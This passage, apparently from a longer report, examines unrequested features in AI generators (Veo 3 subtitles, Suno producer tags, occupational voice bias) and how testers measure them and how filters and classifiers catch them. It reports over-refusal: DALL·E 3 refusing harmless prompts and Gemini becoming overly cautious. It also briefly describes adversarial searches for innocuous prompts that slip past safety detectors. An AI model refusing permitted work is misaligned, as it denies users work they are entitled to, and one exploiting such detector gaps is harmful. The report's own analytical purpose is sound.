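A longer output also gives an unwanted feature more chances to appear. Suppose a feature has a 2% chance of being present in any second of an eight-second clip. If the seconds were independent, the feature would appear in about 15% of clips (1 − 0.98⁸). If it always lasted for the whole clip, it would appear in 2%. Real clips fall between these two figures because each moment depends on the ones around it. A tester therefore has to decide whether to count clips or seconds, since the two can give different values of A.

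### Veo 3's subtitles

MIT Technology Review reported in July 2025 that Veo 3 often added garbled subtitles to clips with dialogue, even when users asked for none. The subtitles were part of the picture, so users couldn't switch them off. Some users paid to generate the clip again, while others cropped the text out or removed it with a separate tool. Google had announced fixes in June, but users were still complaining a month later.

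The suspected cause is the training videos. Many online videos have subtitles burned into the picture, mostly when somebody is speaking. As an invented example, suppose 20% of training clips with speech have subtitles, 1% of those without speech do, and no caption mentions the subtitles. For a model that reproduced these proportions, adding a line of dialogue to the prompt would give A = 0.20 − 0.01 = 0.19.

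The charity logo in the earlier example was tied to a word in the caption. Subtitles are more likely to be tied to the speech itself, whatever the prompt's wording. If so, rephrasing the dialogue won't help much, and subtitles could also appear under a line that the model invented. A tester could check this by generating many clips from prompts without dialogue and comparing how often subtitles appear when somebody speaks anyway and when nobody does.

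This explanation also fits the garbling. Subtitles look much the same across videos, but their words differ, so a model can learn their appearance more easily than their spelling. Text is difficult for video models in general. 24tv.ua's *Як покращити відео з AI*, a March 2026 Ukrainian guide to improving AI videos, lists letters that change shape and words that break off as common faults.

Asking for "no subtitles" may fail because people rarely write captions about what a clip lacks. The training data therefore has few examples of that phrase, while the word "subtitles" probably accompanies clips that have them. Kapwing's *How to Add Accurate Subtitles to Veo 3 Google Gemini Videos* recommends prompt wording that is supposed to reduce the risk of unwanted subtitles. Kapwing isn't a neutral source, since it promotes its own captioning tool. It also reports the opposite complaint, that Veo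 3 sometimes leaves out subtitles when users need them. If both complaints are right, prompts only weakly control whether subtitles appear.

Google DeepMind's current product page, *Veo 3.1*, presents that version as the company's leading video generator. It is unclear how often Veo 3.1 still adds subtitles. The complaints about Veo 3 came from individual users, so they don't show how often that version added them either.

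### Producer tags and familiar voices

A *producer tag* is a short audio signature, often at the start of a pop or rap track, that identifies the producer. It resembles a watermark because the same sound appears on many recordings and a description such as "dark trap beat" is unlikely to mention it. A music generator could easily learn to treat the tag as part of the genre.

In UMG Recordings' *First Amended Complaint* (2026), Universal and Sony allege that Suno, a service that generates songs from text, produced a track called "Rains of Castamere" that begins with the tag of the producer CashMoneyAP, although the prompt didn't refer to him. They infer that Suno trained on recordings that contain the tag. If the allegation is accurate, this is a clear spurious association, but it concerns a single track. The labels also don't quote the prompt alongside the claim, so readers can't tell which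 words produced the tag.

Other examples involve more help from the user. Scienceline's *AI music is more common* (2025) describes a user, Joe Miller, who entered the lyrics "Daytrip took it to ten" and got an approximation of the duo Take a Daytrip's real tag. The model added only the delivery. 404 Media's *Listen to the AI-Generated Ripoff Songs That Got Udio and Suno Sued* describes a Suno song titled "Jason Derulo", in which an imitation of the singer performs his own name. The title suggests that the request included the name.

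The labels also allege that Suno imitated recognisable voices. According to their complaint, even a devoted ABBA fan would struggle to tell the band from the vocals in "Prancing Queen", which came from the prompt "70s pop". However, The Decoder's *AI audio expert accuses music startup Suno of training models* reports that Ed Newton-Rex made a song with this title by entering the lyrics of ABBA's "Dancing Queen" as well as "70s Pop". If it is the same track, the lyrics may be the main reason the vocals resemble ABBA's. The labels' other ABBA example used the prompt "disco abba pop", which names the band. Neither example shows that somebody who enters original lyrics and asks for seventies pop will get ABBA's voices.

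In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court ruled on a different question about Suno, whether it had violated copyrights. The court ruled largely in favour of GEMA, which represents composers, lyricists and music publishers. According to The Decoder's *German court rules AI music generator Suno violated copyrights*, GEMA had entered the original lyrics, style and title of six well-known songs and left the melody, harmony and rhythm open. The court recognised elements of the originals in the results and found that two versions of Suno's model had memorised the songs. It called the prompts "simple and open-ended" and held Suno, not its users, responsible.

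GEMA's case against Suno is weak evidence about general style prompts, however, because few people would type in the full lyrics of a hit by accident, and the case concerned compositions, not voices or producer tags. The ruling can be appealed, and Suno told Music Business Worldwide that it rests on "a fundamental mischaracterization" of the technology (*Suno loses copyright infringement lawsuit brought by GEMA in Germany*).

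In the United States, the labels' claims remain allegations. At the end of October 2026, the court had not decided whether Suno's training was fair use, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying, according to PayAuthors' *Suno asks the court to pause the labels' second suit* (2026). That decision could settle whether Suno was allowed to copy the recordings without establishing how often its models add a tag. Suno is also contesting a proposed class action over musicians' identifying attributes. Adlin's *AI Co. Suno Seeks Toss Of Musicians' Claims It Copies Styles* (2026) reports Suno's argument that copyright doesn't protect an artist's style, which could be true however closely the voices match.

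### Why the tags could persist

Filtering non-music out of training data may do little about tags, because a filter that might remove a podcast would probably miss a two-second tag inside a song. 404 Media's *Hack Reveals Suno AI Music Generator Scraped YouTube, Deezer, and Genius* describes hacked source code, apparently from 2023 and 2024, with a note that "non-music will be filtered out".

Another precaution could strengthen some associations. AI Musicpreneur relays a claim that Suno doesn't give its models artists' names as training metadata. Leaving out the names should make it harder to request an artist directly, but it also leaves the artist's sound associated with the remaining words, such as "70s pop". The same happened with the charity logo that no caption mentioned. When thousands of artists share a description, each voice should be rare in the output. A particular voice is more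 likely to appear in narrow genres dominated by a few performers or producers.

Suno has since ended support for its older models and released v6. According to Engadget's *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright*, Suno said it trained v6 on licensed music and on users' "interactions including creations and preference signals". If those creations include tracks from the older models, the new training data could contain tags paired with prompts that don't mention them. The labels object to this use of old outputs on copyright grounds, and the article doesn't mention any tags in v6's music.

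### How an occupation changes a voice

The evidence for speech is more systematic. Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Gender Bias in Instruction-Guided Speech Synthesis Models*, tested four Parler-TTS models, which take one text to read aloud and another that describes how to read it. For each of 109 occupations, they combined five instructions, such as "Act like a nurse", with ten neutral texts and generated ten samples of each combination, giving 500 samples per occupation. A classifier labelled each voice as male or female.

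The models favoured one gender even when given no occupation, so the researchers compared the results with three baselines: no instruction, general instructions such as "Act like a person", and irrelevant sentences, including one about morning dew.

"Nurse", "midwife", "nanny" and "receptionist" shifted the voices towards female in all four models, against all three baselines. "Fisherman" shifted them towards male, but in one of the smaller models the difference was significant against only one baseline. Kuan and Lee found no significant effect of the occupations on emotion or speaking rate.

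They measured the strength of each shift with standardised residuals, which compare the number of male or female voices with the number expected from the baseline. For "nurse", these ranged from 7.5 to 24.5. A residual grows with the number of samples, so it is better evidence that a shift exists than of its size in percentage points, and it can't replace A. Testing 109 occupations in four models against three baselines makes 1,308 comparisons, and about 65 of them would be significant at the 0.05 level even if occupations had no effect. Chance can't plausibly explain the residuals for "nurse", but it might explain some of those near the threshold.

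The researchers then tried to correct the bias by adding words to the instruction. "Paying attention to diversity" reduced it in two of the models, but in the third it pushed "nurse" and several other occupations further from the baseline. Adding "recognizing that this occupation can be male or female" often turned a male bias into a female one. Another addition, which said that anyone could do the job "irrespective of their gender", had a similar effect, so the word "female", which normally describes the speaker, is probably not the only cause. The models don't seem to treat these phrases as requests for balance.

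This evidence is more limited than the evidence for images. It comes from one family of models and doesn't compare the voices with the training data, whereas Girrbach and colleagues made that comparison for images of thousands of social categories. Kuan and Lee also didn't measure accent, so their results don't show whether an occupation changes it too.

Sound effects need separate tests, because these models only generate speech. A sound-effect model asked for thunder might also generate rain, since recordings of storms often contain both. A tester could compare the output for "thunder" with the output for a similar sound that has no link to rain, such as "distant cannon fire". Many users wouldn't mind the rain, but it would be a problem for a film editor who wants thunder over a dry desert.

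### What frames and transcripts can miss

Developers can check a video by breaking it into parts that existing classifiers can handle. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card*, the video generator's classifiers examine the prompt, output frames and an audio transcript. The card's web version, OpenAI's *Sora 2*, adds descriptions of the output scene to that list. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* specifies that the checks cover multiple frames, which matters because an unrequested gun may be visible only briefly. If a system checked one frame per second, a gun visible for a quarter of a second would have a one in four chance of appearing in a checked frame.

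Comparing a transcript with the prompt would show that Veo 3 gave the police officer a line nobody had asked for. But the transcript couldn't show that the officer's lips weren't moving, and it would normally leave out accent, tone of voice, music and gunshots. In Kuan and Lee's experiment, the same ten texts were read aloud for every occupation, so accurate transcripts would be identical whether the "nurse" sounded male or female.

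Music needs other checks. AI Musicpreneur reports that Suno screens content with Audible Magic, Musixmatch and ACRCloud, companies that help identify existing music or lyrics. This matching is better suited to detecting copied songs than imitations of a singer performing new words. A producer tag may also be too short to match reliably. Developers could instead compile a list of known tags and search for each one, but this would miss any tag not on the list.

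Garbled subtitles are easier to see, but a classifier that looks for sexual or violent content isn't designed to block them. A separate check could search the frames for text and flag any that the user didn't request. It would also flag street signs and shop fronts unless it tracked the text over time. A sign moves across the frame as the camera turns, while a subtitle stays near the bottom and changes as people speak.

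## How testers find and measure spurious associations

A tester who already suspects that one word is associated with one feature only has to count how often the feature appears when the word is in the prompt. The less the tester suspects in advance, the more they rely on other models to choose the words, describe the images and write the prompts, and those models have associations of their own.

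### Counting with and without the word

Suppose a feature appears in 40 of 100 images from a prompt that contains the word, and in 4 of 100 from the same prompt without it. The strength of the association, A, is then 36 percentage points. Two fresh batches would give a slightly different figure, and the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of images. Here it comes to about 10 points, so chance can't explain the difference. If the counts were 4 and 1, the difference would be 3 points and the margin about 4, and the tester couldn't say whether the word did anything. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, which gets expensive for an association that adds a gun to three pictures in a hundred.

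A tester who suspects the word but not the feature can count every object in the pictures. Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, did this automatically for their prompts with different gender words. One model named the objects in each picture, and others located and outlined them. For each object they then calculated

bias score = C₁ / (C₁ + C₂)

where C₁ and C₂ are the numbers of times it appeared with each of two gender words. A score of 0.5 means no preference, and counts of 40 and 4 give 0.91. The score is good for spotting lopsided objects, but it ignores how common they are. An object that appears ten times in 1,000 images with one word and once in 1,000 with the other also scores 0.91, although A is less than one point.

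Wu and colleagues also checked whether each unmentioned object overlapped with the attention map of a word in the prompt. Their example prompt describes young women having a picnic in a park. In the image, a basket overlaps with the map for "picnic", while the grass may not overlap with the map for any word. The basket may therefore be associated with "picnic" specifically, and the grass may come from the scene as a whole.

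### An association test borrowed from psychology

Some associations are hard to measure by counting. For example, a model might draw one group of people in generally gloomier pictures than another. *T2IAT* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) adapts the Implicit Association Test to look for such differences. In the original test, people sort words and pictures into categories as fast as they can. Psychologists take it as a sign of an association if someone sorts faster when women and family share a response key than when women and careers do.

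Wang and colleagues replaced reaction times with similarity between pictures. To test whether a generator links science with men more than it links the arts with men, they

1. generated pictures from neutral prompts on both topics, such as "A photo of a child studying astronomy";
2. replaced "child" with masculine and feminine words and generated more pictures;
3. converted every picture into a list of numbers with CLIP's image encoder;
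4. compared each neutral picture with the masculine and feminine ones on the same topic.

The association for a neutral picture x is

a(x) = average similarity to the masculine pictures − average similarity to the feminine pictures

and the score for the whole test is

S = average a(x) for science − average a(x) for the arts

To test whether chance could explain S, they shuffled the prompts between the two topics 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that gave a score larger in absolute value than the real one. They also divided S by the spread of the individual associations to get an effect size, d, where 0.2 is considered small and 0.8 large.

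They ran eight tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1, with ten images per prompt and hundreds per topic.

| Topics | Attributes | S | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, insects | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | < 0.001 | 1.49 |
| Musical instruments, weapons | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.015 | 0.118 | 0.53 |
| European American, African American | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.011 | 0.270 | 0.32 |
| Light skin, dark skin | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.025 | 0.019 | −1.24 |
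| Straight, gay | Pleasant, unpleasant | 0.033 | 0.003 | 1.11 |
| Judaism, Christianity | Pleasant, unpleasant | −0.003 | 0.442 | −0.10 |
| Science, arts | Male, female | 0.019 | 0.200 | 0.19 |
| Careers, family | Male, female | 0.026 | < 0.001 | 0.64 |

The model's pictures of careers resembled the masculine versions more than its pictures of family did, and this difference was very unlikely to be due to chance. The negative score for skin colour means that the pictures for dark skin were closer to the pleasant ones, the reverse of the usual human bias.

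Nearly all the neutral science pictures that Wang and colleagues show are of boys, yet they found no significant association for science. This may be because S measures a difference between two topics. A model that drew boys for both science and the arts would score near zero, even though counting the boys would reveal the problem. S also doesn't measure how many pictures are affected, since 0.026 is a distance on CLIP's similarity scale. Because CLIP compares whole pictures, a change in background or colour can affect the score, as can a change in the person.

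### Which word is responsible

OpenAI's picnic prompt contained several words that might have caused the nudity. Lin, Monteiro Paes and colleagues (2023), in *Word-Level Explanations for Analyzing Bias in Text-to-Image Models*, automated the search for the responsible one. BERT, a language model that fills gaps in sentences, replaces each word in turn with others that fit. Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws one picture for each new prompt, and CLIP labels the person in it as male or female. If f is "the picture shows a man", then

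influence of a word = P(f | original prompt) − P(f | prompts with that word replaced)

This is A averaged over many substitutes, so one badly chosen substitute matters less.

For "a respected doctor at the hospital", 16% of the people in the pictures were women.

| Word replaced | Share of women afterwards | Influence towards men (points) |
|---|---|---|
| doctor | 53.3% | +37.3 |
| respected | 26.7% | +10.7 |
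| at | 20.0% | +4.0 |
| the | 20.0% | +4.0 |
| a | 13.3% | −2.7 |
| hospital | 0% | −16.0 |

"Doctor" clearly has the largest effect, but the smaller scores are less certain. The shares after replacement are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests batches of about 15 pictures. Even when none of 15 pictures shows a woman, the true share of women could be as high as 18%, so "hospital" may have no effect. BERT's replacements for "respected" also included "female", and a prompt for "a female doctor" produces women whether or not "respected" favours men.

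Replacing one word at a time can also fail to show which words matter. "The ceo of a fortune 500 company" produced only men whichever single word Lin and colleagues replaced, just as the original prompt had, so every word scored zero. When they also replaced words in pairs, "ceo" and "company" had the largest influence. Testing combinations requires many more pictures, however. A seven-word prompt has seven single replacements, 21 pairs and 35 triples, each of which needs its own batch, and a much longer prompt, such as OpenAI's picnic prompt, has many more.

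All of this requires the tester to name the feature in advance, in this case gender. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) removes that requirement by searching for biases that nobody has listed, as well as for the word responsible for a bias.

### Searching without a suspect

In *OpenBias* (2024), a language model proposes possible biases and a question about each, such as what brand a laptop is. The image generator draws ten pictures for each of 100 captions per bias, and a model that answers questions about images counts the results. The method found unrequested Apple logos on laptops, which could be a problem for a company that sells another brand. It also found a tendency to draw trains yellow, which few testers would have thought to check. Its results matched human judgments about the direction of a bias in only 67% of cases, so its findings need checking by hand.

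*AutoDebias* (2025) reports an accuracy of 31.1% for OpenBias and 91.6% for its own method, but the comparison uses AutoDebias's own benchmark, which presumably favors it. The benchmark also shows a more general weakness in using a language model to write the questions before anyone looks at the pictures. Such questions will rarely cover details like spiky hair or a sleeve tattoo, and OpenBias gave no result for these.

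Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, measured how much such a list leaves out. Their method starts from a single prompt. GPT-3 lists ways in which the pictures might be skewed and writes counterfactual prompts for each, and the generator draws 48 pictures per prompt. A vision-language model then answers questions about every picture. Its answers become a list of concepts with counts, and the overlap between the lists for two prompts is

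overlap = Σ min(wᵢ, wᵢ′) / Σ max(wᵢ, wᵢ′)

where wᵢ and wᵢ′ are the counts of concept i for each prompt. In an invented example, "man" comes up 40 times and "glasses" 30 times for "a computer programmer", and each comes up 10 times for "a female computer programmer". The overlap is (10 + 10) / (40 + 30), or about 0.29. If the original pictures overlap much more with one counterfactual than with the others, the prompt leans in that direction. The lists themselves are probably more useful than the score for finding surprises, because glasses appear there even if nobody asked about eyewear.

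Chinchure and colleagues then asked people which types of bias might affect the pictures for 100 prompts. People agreed with 90% of GPT-3's suggestions, but GPT-3 had suggested only 54% of the types that people picked. It had suggested 87% of the well-known social biases they picked, such as gender and age, so the types it missed were mostly incidental features, a category that includes moons, logos and yellow trains.

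*MineTheGap* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of prompts. A language model writes a varied batch of prompts and plausible variations of each. For "a photo of a nurse", the variations might specify different genders, styles and surroundings. The generator draws a set of pictures for each original prompt, and CLIP compares them with that prompt's variations. A prompt gets a bad score if some variations match none of the pictures, or if some pictures match none of the variations. The program keeps the prompts with the worst scores, asks the language model to alter them, adds some new random ones and repeats the test.

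When prompted for a nurse, all three generators tested drew mostly women, as expected. But Stable Diffusion 2.1 also drew most of its nurses in black and white, and FLUX.1 Schnell often drew them wearing masks. A tester who measured only gender would have missed both associations.

Cohen and colleagues checked their score against US labour statistics. Their ranking of occupations by bias correlated at 0.72 with how lopsided the real workforces are, slightly better than the 0.68 of an earlier method built for social biases. Measured bias also increased as they raised the guidance setting in three Stable Diffusion models, which fits the theoretical argument that guidance strengthens associations.

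However, the method detects low variety, so it suits features that appear in most of the pictures. A gun that appears in one picture out of 200 hardly changes the variety of the set, and a batch of 15 or 20 pictures usually won't include it.

Automation makes it practical to test many models. *Exploring Bias in over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) applies the same measurements to more than a hundred, but the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed about 56,240 at the time.

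### Associations inside the encoder and the judge

Three of these methods use CLIP to evaluate the images, and early versions of Stable Diffusion use its text encoder. A single spurious association in CLIP could therefore affect both the generated images and their scores.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Spelunka*, look for unexpected associations in CLIP and similar vision-language models directly, without generating any pictures. They start with a collection of existing photographs and a query, such as "person". A captioning model describes every photograph, and a language model extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions. The model under test then ranks the photographs by how well they fit the query. For each extracted feature e,

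Δ(e) = share of the top-ranked photographs with e − share of all photographs with e

Testers gave the model AIMv2 the query "person" and compared the top-ranked faces with the whole collection. Among the top-ranked faces, Asian women were 18.7 percentage points more common, Asian men 16.9 points and smiling people 12.3 points. AIMv2 also ranked smiling faces higher for the query "good". The testers repeated the test on a second collection of faces to check whether such associations came from the models rather than from one set of photographs. Of 15 associations from several models, 14 kept the same direction.

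This test measures ranking, so it doesn't show that a generator built on the same encoder would draw more smiling people. A tester can check the associations it finds in a generator with the one-word test. The associations have more direct consequences when such a model is used to judge generated pictures. If a tester uses AIMv2 to rank pictures by how well they fit "a good person", the ranking will partly depend on who is smiling.

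The captioning model makes mistakes too, and Parent and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, these don't change the direction of a result. Suppose the captions mention a feature in a share α of the photographs that have it, and wrongly in a share β of those that don't. The expected result is then

observed Δ = (α − β) × true Δ

If the captions mention a tie in 60% of the photographs that show one and in 5% of those that don't, a true difference of 10 percentage points shrinks to 5.5.

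The proof requires α and β to be the same for the top-ranked photographs as for the rest. A judge of generated pictures can easily violate the equivalent assumption. For example, a judge that has itself learned to link wolves with moons might mistake a bright patch of sky for a moon in 12% of moonless wolf pictures but only 2% of moonless dog pictures. A tester who swaps "wolf" for "dog" would then measure A = 0.10 even if no picture contains a moon, and generating more pictures would only make the tester more confident in the wrong answer. The opposite error is also possible, since a judge that has learned to link nurses with masks might fail to report masks because they are expected.

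Most tests of these judges don't measure errors that depend on a picture's subject. Chinchure and colleagues estimated that their vision-language model gave a wrong answer 18% of the time. When they simulated errors at that rate, the overlap scores changed by about 5% and the final bias scores by 13%. But the simulation gave every picture the same independent chance of an error, so it left out errors that depend on the subject. Lin and colleagues checked CLIP on 200,000 photographs of celebrities, and it labelled almost all the women and 96% of the men correctly. However, celebrity portraits are much easier to label than generated pictures of surgeons in masks. A more relevant check would be to have people label a sample of pictures from both halves of a counterfactual prompt pair, and then calculate the judge's error rate for each half.

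### Harmless prompts and unsafe pictures

Developers often care less about which word triggers an unsafe image than about how often innocent users get one. They can measure this directly by sending harmless prompts and counting the unsafe images. *ART* (2024) contains two such counts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 without its safety filter.

For the first count, the researchers randomly selected 255 captions from MSCOCO, a collection of captioned everyday photographs. Text detectors classified 248 of them as safe, and the model generated five images for each of those. Image detectors flagged at least one image as unsafe for 16 of the 248 captions, or 6.45%.

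The researchers attribute this mainly to oversensitive detectors, and the arithmetic supports that explanation. Six detectors checked each of a caption's five pictures, so every caption went through 30 checks. If one alarm was enough to flag a caption, a *false positive rate* (the share of acceptable pictures that a detector wrongly flags) of just 0.22% per detector would produce about 16 flagged captions from harmless pictures. One detector, Q16, also raised half of the 24 alarms. The 6.45% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate for captions like these.

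For the second count, testers used language and vision models to search for prompts that sounded harmless but led to unsafe pictures. On average across seven categories of harm, 56% of the resulting prompts passed the text detectors and then produced at least one flagged picture in five. The averages were 58% and 63% for two other versions of Stable Diffusion.

The difference between 6% and 56% comes mostly from how the researchers obtained the prompts. The captions describe ordinary scenes, while the search targeted a chosen category of harm. The search shows that deliberate testing can find many failures, but it provides little evidence of how often a typical user would encounter one. OpenAI's 0.7% for DALL·E 3 has the same limitation.

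Both counts also depend on whose idea of "unsafe" the detectors learned. The people who labelled the training pictures for Q16 were mostly North American, and three researchers from Asia labelled those for two of the other detectors. Using several detectors reduces the chance of missing something that one group finds offensive, but it adds false alarms and still doesn't account for people whose standards none of the labellers shared.

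### What a clean result rules out

Even a perfect judge can't find a failure that isn't in the sample. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent images is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, which is roughly

p = 3 / n

Zero failures in 1,000 images therefore only shows that the rate is probably below about 0.3%.

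A failure rate of 0.3% may be good enough for a small studio, but not for a very large service. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI now supplies the image models inside Adobe’s creative studio*, OpenAI says that people create more than 3 billion images a week with ChatGPT and its image API, a figure that nobody has independently audited. At that volume, a 0.3% rate would mean 9 million bad images a week, and even one failure per million would mean 3,000. To show that the rate is probably below one in a million, a tester would need about 3 million images with no failures. An automatic judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag around 3,000 of them, and people would have to check each one.

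Failures caused by spurious associations are concentrated in certain prompts, however, so they are harder to find by random sampling but easier to find by guessing which words cause them. Suppose that a word occurs in one prompt out of 100,000 and adds a gun to 30% of the pictures generated from those prompts. That is three failures per million images, or 9,000 a week at OpenAI's volume. A tester who generated one picture for each of 100,000 randomly chosen prompts would have only about a one in four chance of seeing any of these failures, while one who suspected the word could generate 100 pictures from a single prompt containing it and expect about 30 to have an added gun.

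## Checks on the prompt and on the finished image

Testers can't anticipate every word that causes trouble, so a service also has to check prompts and images as users create them. A *prompt filter*, which checks the text before generation, can stop many bad requests, but it lets OpenAI's picnic prompt through because the wording is harmless.

A stricter prompt filter wouldn't help much, because it makes one decision for all the pictures a prompt could produce. In the invented picnic example, 24 of 200 pictures showed a half-naked person. Blocking the prompt would prevent those 24 but also the 176 harmless ones, or about seven harmless pictures for each bad one. If a prompt goes wrong once in 1,000 attempts, blocking it would prevent 999 harmless pictures for each bad one. Only a check on the finished picture can separate the bad from the harmless, so a service has to rely mainly on that check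 to stop unsolicited content.

### What a prompt filter can still do

The simplest prompt filter is a *blocklist*, a list of words and phrases that the service refuses. OpenAI based DALL·E 3's blocklists on its search for risks, its work on DALL·E 2, and results from early users. A blocklist works well when the word itself is the problem, such as the name of a politician whom the service won't depict.

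Blocking a word in prompts is a poor remedy for a spurious association, because people also need the word for innocent purposes. If Meta had blocked "Palestinian", WhatsApp would have produced fewer stickers of armed boys, but nobody could have asked for a sticker of a Palestinian wedding. A service could instead use its list of words to decide which pictures to inspect more strictly.

Text classifiers score a whole message, so they can in principle distinguish a request to shoot a portrait from one to shoot a person. DALL·E 3 used such classifiers on the messages between ChatGPT and its users. In practice, filters can still react to individual words. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested image generators on prompts that sound harmful but aren't. DALL·E 3 refused one about using fireworks to destroy infrastructure in the video game Minecraft.

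Cheng and colleagues also had a language model turn a sample of the harmless prompts into harmful versions. In ChatGPT, DALL·E 3 refused 74% of the harmless prompts about illegal activities and 67% of the harmful ones. With 100 prompts of each kind, the difference could be due to chance, but a filter that responded to the prompts' meaning should have refused far more of the harmful ones.

A filter that reads only the user's words also misses anything that prompt rewriting adds. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026), ChatGPT Images 2.0 checks the request before it reaches the image generator, then checks all the text that goes into the generator. The second check can catch a gun that rewriting added to the prompt, but not one that appears only in the image.

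### How rewriting suppresses a default, and how it fails

Prompt rewriting can make unsolicited content less likely before any picture exists. If f is an unwanted feature and d stands for the different ways of filling in a missing detail, then

P(f | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(f | prompt, d)

If a rewritten prompt states the detail, only one term of this sum remains. As an invented example, suppose the model sets 30% of its picnics on a hot day and draws a half-naked person in 36% of those, but in only 2% of the rest. The overall rate is 0.30 × 0.36 + 0.70 × 0.02, or about 12%. Adding "on a cool autumn afternoon" to the prompt would lower the rate to about 2%. Adding a detail unrelated to clothing or weather, such as the pattern of the blanket, would probably not change the rate.

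OpenAI used this method to make the people in DALL·E 3's pictures more varied. When a user asked for "A portrait of a veterinarian", ChatGPT wrote several fuller descriptions, and OpenAI adjusted ChatGPT's instructions so that the descriptions covered a wider range of people. The additions have to vary between requests, because always adding the same kind of person would only replace one default with another.

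OpenAI scored how closely the rewritten prompts matched the behaviour it wanted, on a scale that is meaningful only for comparisons. Adjusting the instructions raised the score from 60.8 to 64.0, and adding a second round of rewriting by a specially trained version of GPT-3.5 raised it to 77.1. OpenAI released the system without the second round because it added delay and complexity, so users got about a fifth of the full improvement.

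Early versions also added people the user hadn't asked for and gave human characteristics to non-human things, as with the tiny potato kings. OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting a prompt can change its meaning and introduce new biases.

Google's Gemini app failed much more publicly in February 2024. Gizmodo (2024) describes outrage over its pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and over its apparent refusal to draw white people. On 22 February, Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Google had paused the feature.

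Raghavan (2024), a Google senior vice president, gave two causes the next day in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. The first was that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The second was that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts. Raghavan didn't say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts, by further training or in some other way.

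The first cause shows a difficulty for any automatic correction. Raghavan gave "football players" as an example of a prompt that should produce variety. Neither that prompt nor "Vikings" mentions ethnicity, but the historically accurate range is much narrower for Vikings. A system that adds variety whenever a prompt doesn't specify ethnicity will treat both prompts the same way. OpenAI's later tests of its GPT-4o generator covered both kinds of prompt.

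Developers can also rewrite risky prompts to make them safer. XSafeAI's *A Safety Report* says Google's Nano Banana Pro modifies such prompts and produces milder images, while a competitor, Seedream 4.5, tends either to block the request or to let harmful content through. On a benchmark of risky prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, compared with 40% of Seedream's. The two systems differ in other ways too, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of rewriting.

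### Inside DALL·E 3's output classifier

OpenAI's account of DALL·E 3 describes in unusual detail how the company built the classifier that checks generated images for sexual content. CLIP's image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, and a small model turns these into a safety score. OpenAI trained only the small model and left the encoder unchanged.

This design takes little compute to train and runs fast, and others use it too. NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, for example, is a small model that takes CLIP's numbers and returns a score from 0 for safe to 1 for "not safe for work". But the small model can't recover anything CLIP leaves out, and it may inherit CLIP's spurious associations.

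OpenAI first had to label the training images. It began by using a text classifier to label prompts as safe or unsafe, then gave each image its prompt's label. Some of these labels were wrong, because a flagged prompt could still produce a harmless image.

The opposite error, which OpenAI doesn't discuss, matters more for spurious associations. If a harmless prompt produced a picture of a half-naked picnicker, that picture would have entered the training set as an example of a safe image. The classifier would then have learned to approve similar pictures, which a prompt filter can't prevent.

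OpenAI corrected the labels using a Microsoft service that estimates how likely an image is to be sexually suggestive. The service's yes-or-no results proved unreliable, so OpenAI used its confidence scores instead. It ranked the images by score, had people check a sample of 1,024, used those checks to choose a threshold, and relabelled the whole set.

Some pictures were harmless except for one small area. To create training examples of this kind, OpenAI took 100,000 sexual images and 100,000 harmless ones, and pasted a sexual image over a random fifth of each harmless one. A classifier trained only on these could have learned to detect pasted rectangles, so OpenAI made a second set with another harmless image pasted in the same place. The two versions work like a counterfactual prompt pair because they differ only in what the patch contains.

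Finally, OpenAI stopped running the classifier on only a central crop, which misses the edges of a wide or tall picture. The improved version scores three overlapping crops and keeps the highest score.

| Version of the classifier | General test set: bad images detected | General test set: harmless images flagged | Early-trial images: bad images detected | 64 hard images: detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
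| Labels mainly from prompts | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% |
| Better training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% |
| Cut-and-paste images added | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% |
| Three crops | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% |

Each row adds one change to the row above. Cleaning the labels cut the false positive rate from 16.9% to 9.6%, and detection improved on two of the three sets.

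The last column shows the largest change, from one of the 64 images detected to 50. Many of these images had small offensive areas, which the cut-and-paste examples and the extra crops were meant to help detect. But the first version detected so few that OpenAI may have picked images that version was known to miss, in which case almost any change would have looked like an improvement. The cut-and-paste images made no difference to detection on the early-trial images, so small offensive areas were probably uncommon there.

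The 10.4% false positive rate is also probably too low for wide pictures. Scoring three crops and keeping the highest score should flag more pictures of every kind, but neither figure for the general test set changed. The most likely explanation is that this set contained square images, for which all three crops are the same. If each crop of a wide picture had an independent 10.4% chance of a false alarm, the false positive rate would be 28%. The crops overlap, so the true rate should be lower than that.

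### Why most flagged pictures could be harmless

If bad pictures are rare, a classifier that detects 93.9% of them and flags 10.4% of harmless ones will be wrong about nearly all the pictures it flags. For example, if one picture in 1,000 is bad, a set of 100,000 pictures contains 100 bad ones, and the classifier flags about 94 of them. It also flags about 10,390 of the 99,900 harmless pictures, so fewer than 1% of the flagged pictures are bad.

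In general, if r is the share of bad pictures, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

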